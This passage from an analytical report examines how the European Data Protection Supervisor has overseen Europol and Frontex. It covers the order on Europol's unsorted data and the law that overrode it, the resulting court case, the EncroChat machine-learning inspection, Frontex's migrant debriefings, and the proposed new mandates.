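The delay is partly explained by a practical difficulty. Dozens of countries connect to the databases, and new matching software has to be tested with all of them while the borders stay open. This is a weaker reason for postponing accuracy records and tests, because eu-LISA could keep the records and run the tests without replacing anything.

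An AI component of ETIAS gets the extra years if it starts before August 2027, but must comply at once if it starts after the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. But the Act may not apply to the screening rules if the system only compares applications with combinations that people have written. In that case, the rights board, the data protection authorities and the courts would remain the main checks on those rules after 2030.

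## What happened when an EU-level supervisor checked Europol and Frontex

The EDPS's record at Europol and Frontex helps test whether EU-level supervision provides better accountability than national supervision. The EDPS has supervised Europol since 2017, when it took over from a joint body of national data protection authorities, and it also supervises Frontex. It found serious breaches at both agencies. Frontex stopped the practice in question within days, but EU legislators changed the law so that Europol could keep the data.

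### Wide access, small fines

Under the data protection rules in EDPS (2019), the EDPS can demand any information it needs from an EU agency, see all the personal data the agency holds and enter its premises. If it finds a breach, it can reprimand the agency, ban the processing, impose a fine or refer the case to the Court of Justice. Europol, Frontex and eu-LISA also have their own laws with specific rules on supervision, according to the EDPS's mandate review (EDPS, 2025).

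The EDPS (2026) plan for its new role under the AI Act separates checks before use, when the EDPS assesses and certifies certain systems, from checks afterwards. EU Law Live reports that the EDPS set up an AI unit in October 2024 and has asked EU bodies which high-risk AI they use. Answering was voluntary, so an agency could leave a system out.

The EDPS's fines are small compared with those that companies face.

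| Breach | Highest fine for an EU body | Highest fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Using a banned AI system | €1.5 million | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Other breaches of the AI Act | €750,000 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Breaching basic data protection principles | €50,000, and €500,000 a year in total | €20 million or 4% of turnover |

Under data protection law, the EDPS can fine an EU body only if it has ignored an order. Frontex has a budget of more than €1 billion a year, so even the largest fine would be less than 0.15% of that. The money would go back into the EU budget, which pays for most of Frontex's work. The EDPS therefore has to rely on orders and bans.

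### Europol's unsorted data

National police forces send Europol copies of seized phones, computers and servers. Europol may process data only about certain categories of people, such as suspects, victims, witnesses and suspects' contacts. If Spanish police seize a hosting company's server because a drug gang used it, the server may also hold the emails of thousands of other customers, and Europol cannot tell who belongs to which category until it has gone through them. *EDPS Orders Erasure of Personal Data Not Categorised by Europol* (Riehle, 2022) explains that some datasets were so large that Europol never sorted them this way.

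Europol's director raised the problem with the EDPS in April 2019. The EDPS opened an inquiry and admonished Europol in September 2020 for storing large volumes of unsorted data. Europol took some measures, but the EDPS (2022) reported that Europol had not complied with all its requests. On 3 January 2022 the EDPS ordered Europol to sort new datasets within six months of receiving them and to delete data on anyone without an established link to crime. Europol had a year to deal with the datasets it already held, which The Guardian put at at least four petabytes.

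Europol replied that the order would harm its analysis of large datasets for national police, and the EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, called the risk "huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022). Their concern was reasonable, because a phone number that seems irrelevant in the first six months of an investigation may identify a gang's banker in the second year. But the same reasoning could justify keeping everyone's data indefinitely, which the categories were supposed to prevent.

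#### The law that replaced the order

The Commission had proposed wider powers for Europol in December 2020, so the reform was not simply a reaction to the order. But Agence Europe reports that the French government, which was chairing the Council's negotiations in early 2022, looked for a way to legalise the existing datasets, which member states considered crucial to their investigations. The new regulation took effect on 28 June 2022, less than six months after the order.

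The amended Europol Regulation gave Europol up to 18 months to sort new data, or up to three years in justified cases. Two transitional provisions, Articles 74a and 74b, let Europol sort the data it already held within similar time limits. Europol could also keep using unsorted data in a continuing investigation if the country that sent the data confirmed that the country itself was authorised to process it. The supervisor's deadline for the old datasets had not yet passed when these rules took effect, so nobody knows whether Europol would have obeyed the supervisor's order.

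Although legislators overruled the EDPS's most important decision, the same law strengthened supervision, for example by giving the EDPS the power to fine Europol for ignoring its orders.

#### Four years in court

The EDPS sued the European Parliament and the Council in September 2022. It wanted to protect legal certainty for individuals and stop legislators from changing the rules after the fact, according to ITPro's *EU watchdog fights against rules permitting Europol's ‘unlawful’ data practices*. It argued that the provisions had retroactively legalised Europol's practice and in effect cancelled the EDPS's order, according to eucrim's *General Court*.

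The EU's General Court dismissed the case in September 2023 without examining the law itself, because the provisions did not directly affect the EDPS's legal situation (CJEU's *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023)). The EDPS appealed. In May 2025 an Advocate General advised the Court of Justice that the EDPS had the right to sue, but the Court disagreed on 17 November 2026. According to a critical commentary, *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* (Alexandersson, 2026), the Court held that the EDPS, unlike the EU's main institutions, must show that a law directly affects its own legal position, and that it had not formally lost any powers.

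A regulator usually cannot sue a legislature over a law it dislikes, so the ruling makes sense as a rule about who may sue. But the EDPS was complaining more narrowly that legislators had reversed its decision in a particular case. The Court protected supervisors in 2014 by ruling that Hungary could not end a commissioner's term early, but a government may still be able to have a supervisor's decision undone by law.

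The Court did not decide whether the 2022 provisions are valid. The institutions and governments that could have challenged them directly had just negotiated them. A person whose data Europol kept could still question their validity in their own case, but would first have to know that Europol had the data.

### Machine learning without records

In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and Europol received a copy of the messages. Europol staff began training machine-learning models on this data to help analysts sort it, without first consulting the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). They stopped in early 2021 so that Europol could consult the EDPS.

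EDPS inspectors examined the project later that year. Staff had written hardly any documentation while developing the models and had not considered the risk of bias or the models' statistical accuracy, according to inspection records that the Greek newsroom Solomon reported on in 2025. Europol's analysts thought it very unlikely that the models would wrongly implicate anyone. Europol never used the models in its investigations.

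The inspectors examined the project before the models could affect anyone, which few of the supervisors of predictive policing managed. They also looked at how staff had built the models, whereas outside auditors usually see only the results. But documentation that staff write afterwards cannot show which data they tried and rejected, or whether they noticed errors at the time. The 2022 law has since explicitly allowed Europol to use personal data from investigations to develop new tools, if it assesses the risks and informs the EDPS before a project starts.

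The EDPS has the right to see everything, but it cannot use that right to check a system it does not know exists. Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol shadow IT* reports that Europol concealed one of its tools from the EDPS until 2019, two years after the EDPS became its supervisor. The EDPS said the evidence might point to more widespread uncontrolled processing than Europol had acknowledged. In July 2026 the migration campaign group Front-Lex asked the EDPS to ban any Europol processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reports that the EDPS has opened a new investigation.

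### Frontex's interviews with migrants

Frontex officers interview people who have just crossed a border about their route and the smugglers who helped them. Frontex calls these interviews debriefings. It used them for risk analysis (forecasting where and how people will cross) and sent reports on suspected smugglers to Europol.

The EDPS audited Frontex's interviews with migrants in autumn 2022 and reported in May 2023. Frontex could not guarantee that people took part voluntarily, because officers interviewed them while they were in detention or unable to leave freely. Interviewees might also incriminate themselves, according to audit extracts in WTOP's *EU data authority launches probe into Frontex migrant interview breaches* (2023). The EDPS doubted that the information was reliable enough for risk analysis and warned that it could lead Frontex to target some groups unfairly. If an exhausted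 interviewee names the wrong person as the boat driver, for example, the mistake may affect both that person and others who later travel the same route.

The auditors also found that Frontex sent its reports to Europol automatically, without checking each time whether Europol strictly needed them. The EDPS held that Frontex may not systematically collect information about suspects on its own initiative, because that is a job for Europol and national police. Eurasia Review's *Frontex Illegally Processing Migrants’ Data, EU Watchdog Says* explains that Frontex was also not allowed to carry out criminal analysis for its own purposes.

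Frontex stopped the transfers five days after the audit report. In January 2025 the EDPS reprimanded the agency for what it called a severe breach, but went no further because Frontex had reacted quickly. In the meantime, Frontex had shared data on suspects with Europol only once, after assessing that case individually. The two agencies also began to draw up criteria for future transfers, according to *Frontex Reprimanded for Data Exchange with Europol* (Riehle, 2025).

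Frontex's quick response is the best result in the EDPS's record. It also suggests that most of the transfers were unnecessary, since Frontex made only one in the period after it started checking. But a reprimand does not remove names from the files of an agency that already has them. Le Monde, El País and Solomon reported in 2025 that Frontex had collected data from 13,000 people in these interviews, and members of the European Parliament have since spoken of tens of thousands. Many of the people whom interviewees named probably do not know that Frontex told Europol about them.

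### What the proposed mandates would change

The Commission proposed a new Europol law on 24 June 2026 that would entirely replace the current one, according to the European Parliament's *New Europol Regulation*. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. Europol would work more closely with private companies, have more staff in member states and receive more data from national police, who would have stronger duties to provide it. Bellaert (2026) argues in *With greater power comes no extra accountability* that the proposal makes these changes without fixing existing weaknesses in accountability.

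Critics object most to the changes in supervision. EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* points to two:

- Europol could start sensitive processing without the EDPS's prior approval if it considers the work "urgent and necessary", or if the EDPS gives no opinion within two months.
- Europol's internal data protection officer would take over from the EDPS in cases where Europol departs from its normal rules.

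The urgency exception is not entirely new, because the 2022 law already lets Europol start before the EDPS has finished its review if there is an immediate threat. Its effect will depend on how broadly the final text defines urgency. Computer Weekly's *EU proposes tech backed expansion of Europol policing agency* describes urgency and the missed deadline as both required, which would make the exception narrower.

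The second change would matter more. An internal officer knows the agency well and may hear of a problem first, but the agency can ignore the officer's advice, as the Dutch foreign ministry did when its own officer told it to stop profiling visa applicants. Eunews reports that the EDPS supports a stronger Europol but wants clearer rules on supervision and stricter limits on why and for how long Europol may keep data.

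The Commission has also announced plans for a new Frontex mandate. A separate proposal on the data protection rules for EU bodies would change how Frontex is supervised. In that proposal, the European Commission (2026) acknowledges that Frontex's founding law, unlike Europol's, does not regulate how the EDPS supervises data from operations. The proposal would give the EDPS the same powers over all these agencies, modelled on those it has had over Europol since 2022. If both proposals pass, the EDPS would gain clearer powers over Frontex, while Europol would gain more room to act without the EDPS.

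### How the EDPS compares with national supervisors

The EDPS had a clear advantage in the Frontex case because it supervises both the agency that sent the data and the one that received it, while intelligence overseers usually see only one side of an exchange. It could also act without waiting for a ministry, a parliament or a journalist. National data protection authorities have similar powers over police data, but Italy's and Sweden's decisions on facial recognition are among the few visible cases of authorities using those powers to stop or punish a police force.

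The EDPS, though an EU body, was not protected from the governments whose police use Europol. Ministers from those governments sit in the Council and wanted to keep the data their own forces had sent. Italy's government also bypassed its supervisor by changing the law, but it took five years and added safeguards, while the EU took less than six months.

People in some countries can challenge a national law of this kind more easily than an EU law. Campaigners in Germany challenged Hesse's police law directly in the Constitutional Court without proving that police had analysed their data. An individual can rarely challenge an EU regulation directly, because EU law requires them to show that it concerns them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else.

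The EDPS also sees little of what happens before data reaches an agency or after it leaves. In the example of the seized server, only Spanish authorities can examine whether the police seized it lawfully. If Europol's analysis leads French police to a customer of the hosting company, the French supervisor has to check what they did with the lead. The 2022 law made this limit more important. It let Europol keep old data if a country confirmed that it was authorised to process the data, but the EDPS cannot investigate a national police force to check whether that was true. If the new mandate obliges countries to send more data, Europol will hold more information whose origin the EDPS cannot check.

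In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that when Europol and a country handle data together, both are liable for any harm, so victims do not have to prove which of them caused it. The Court awarded €2,000 to Marián Kočner, a Slovak businessman, after intimate messages from his phone had leaked to the press. But victims still have to prove that they suffered harm. In March 2026 the Court rejected a claim over data that national authorities had sent to Europol, in a case that depended partly on whether the damage was real (CJEU's *FF v European Union Agency for Criminal Justice Cooperation* (2026)).
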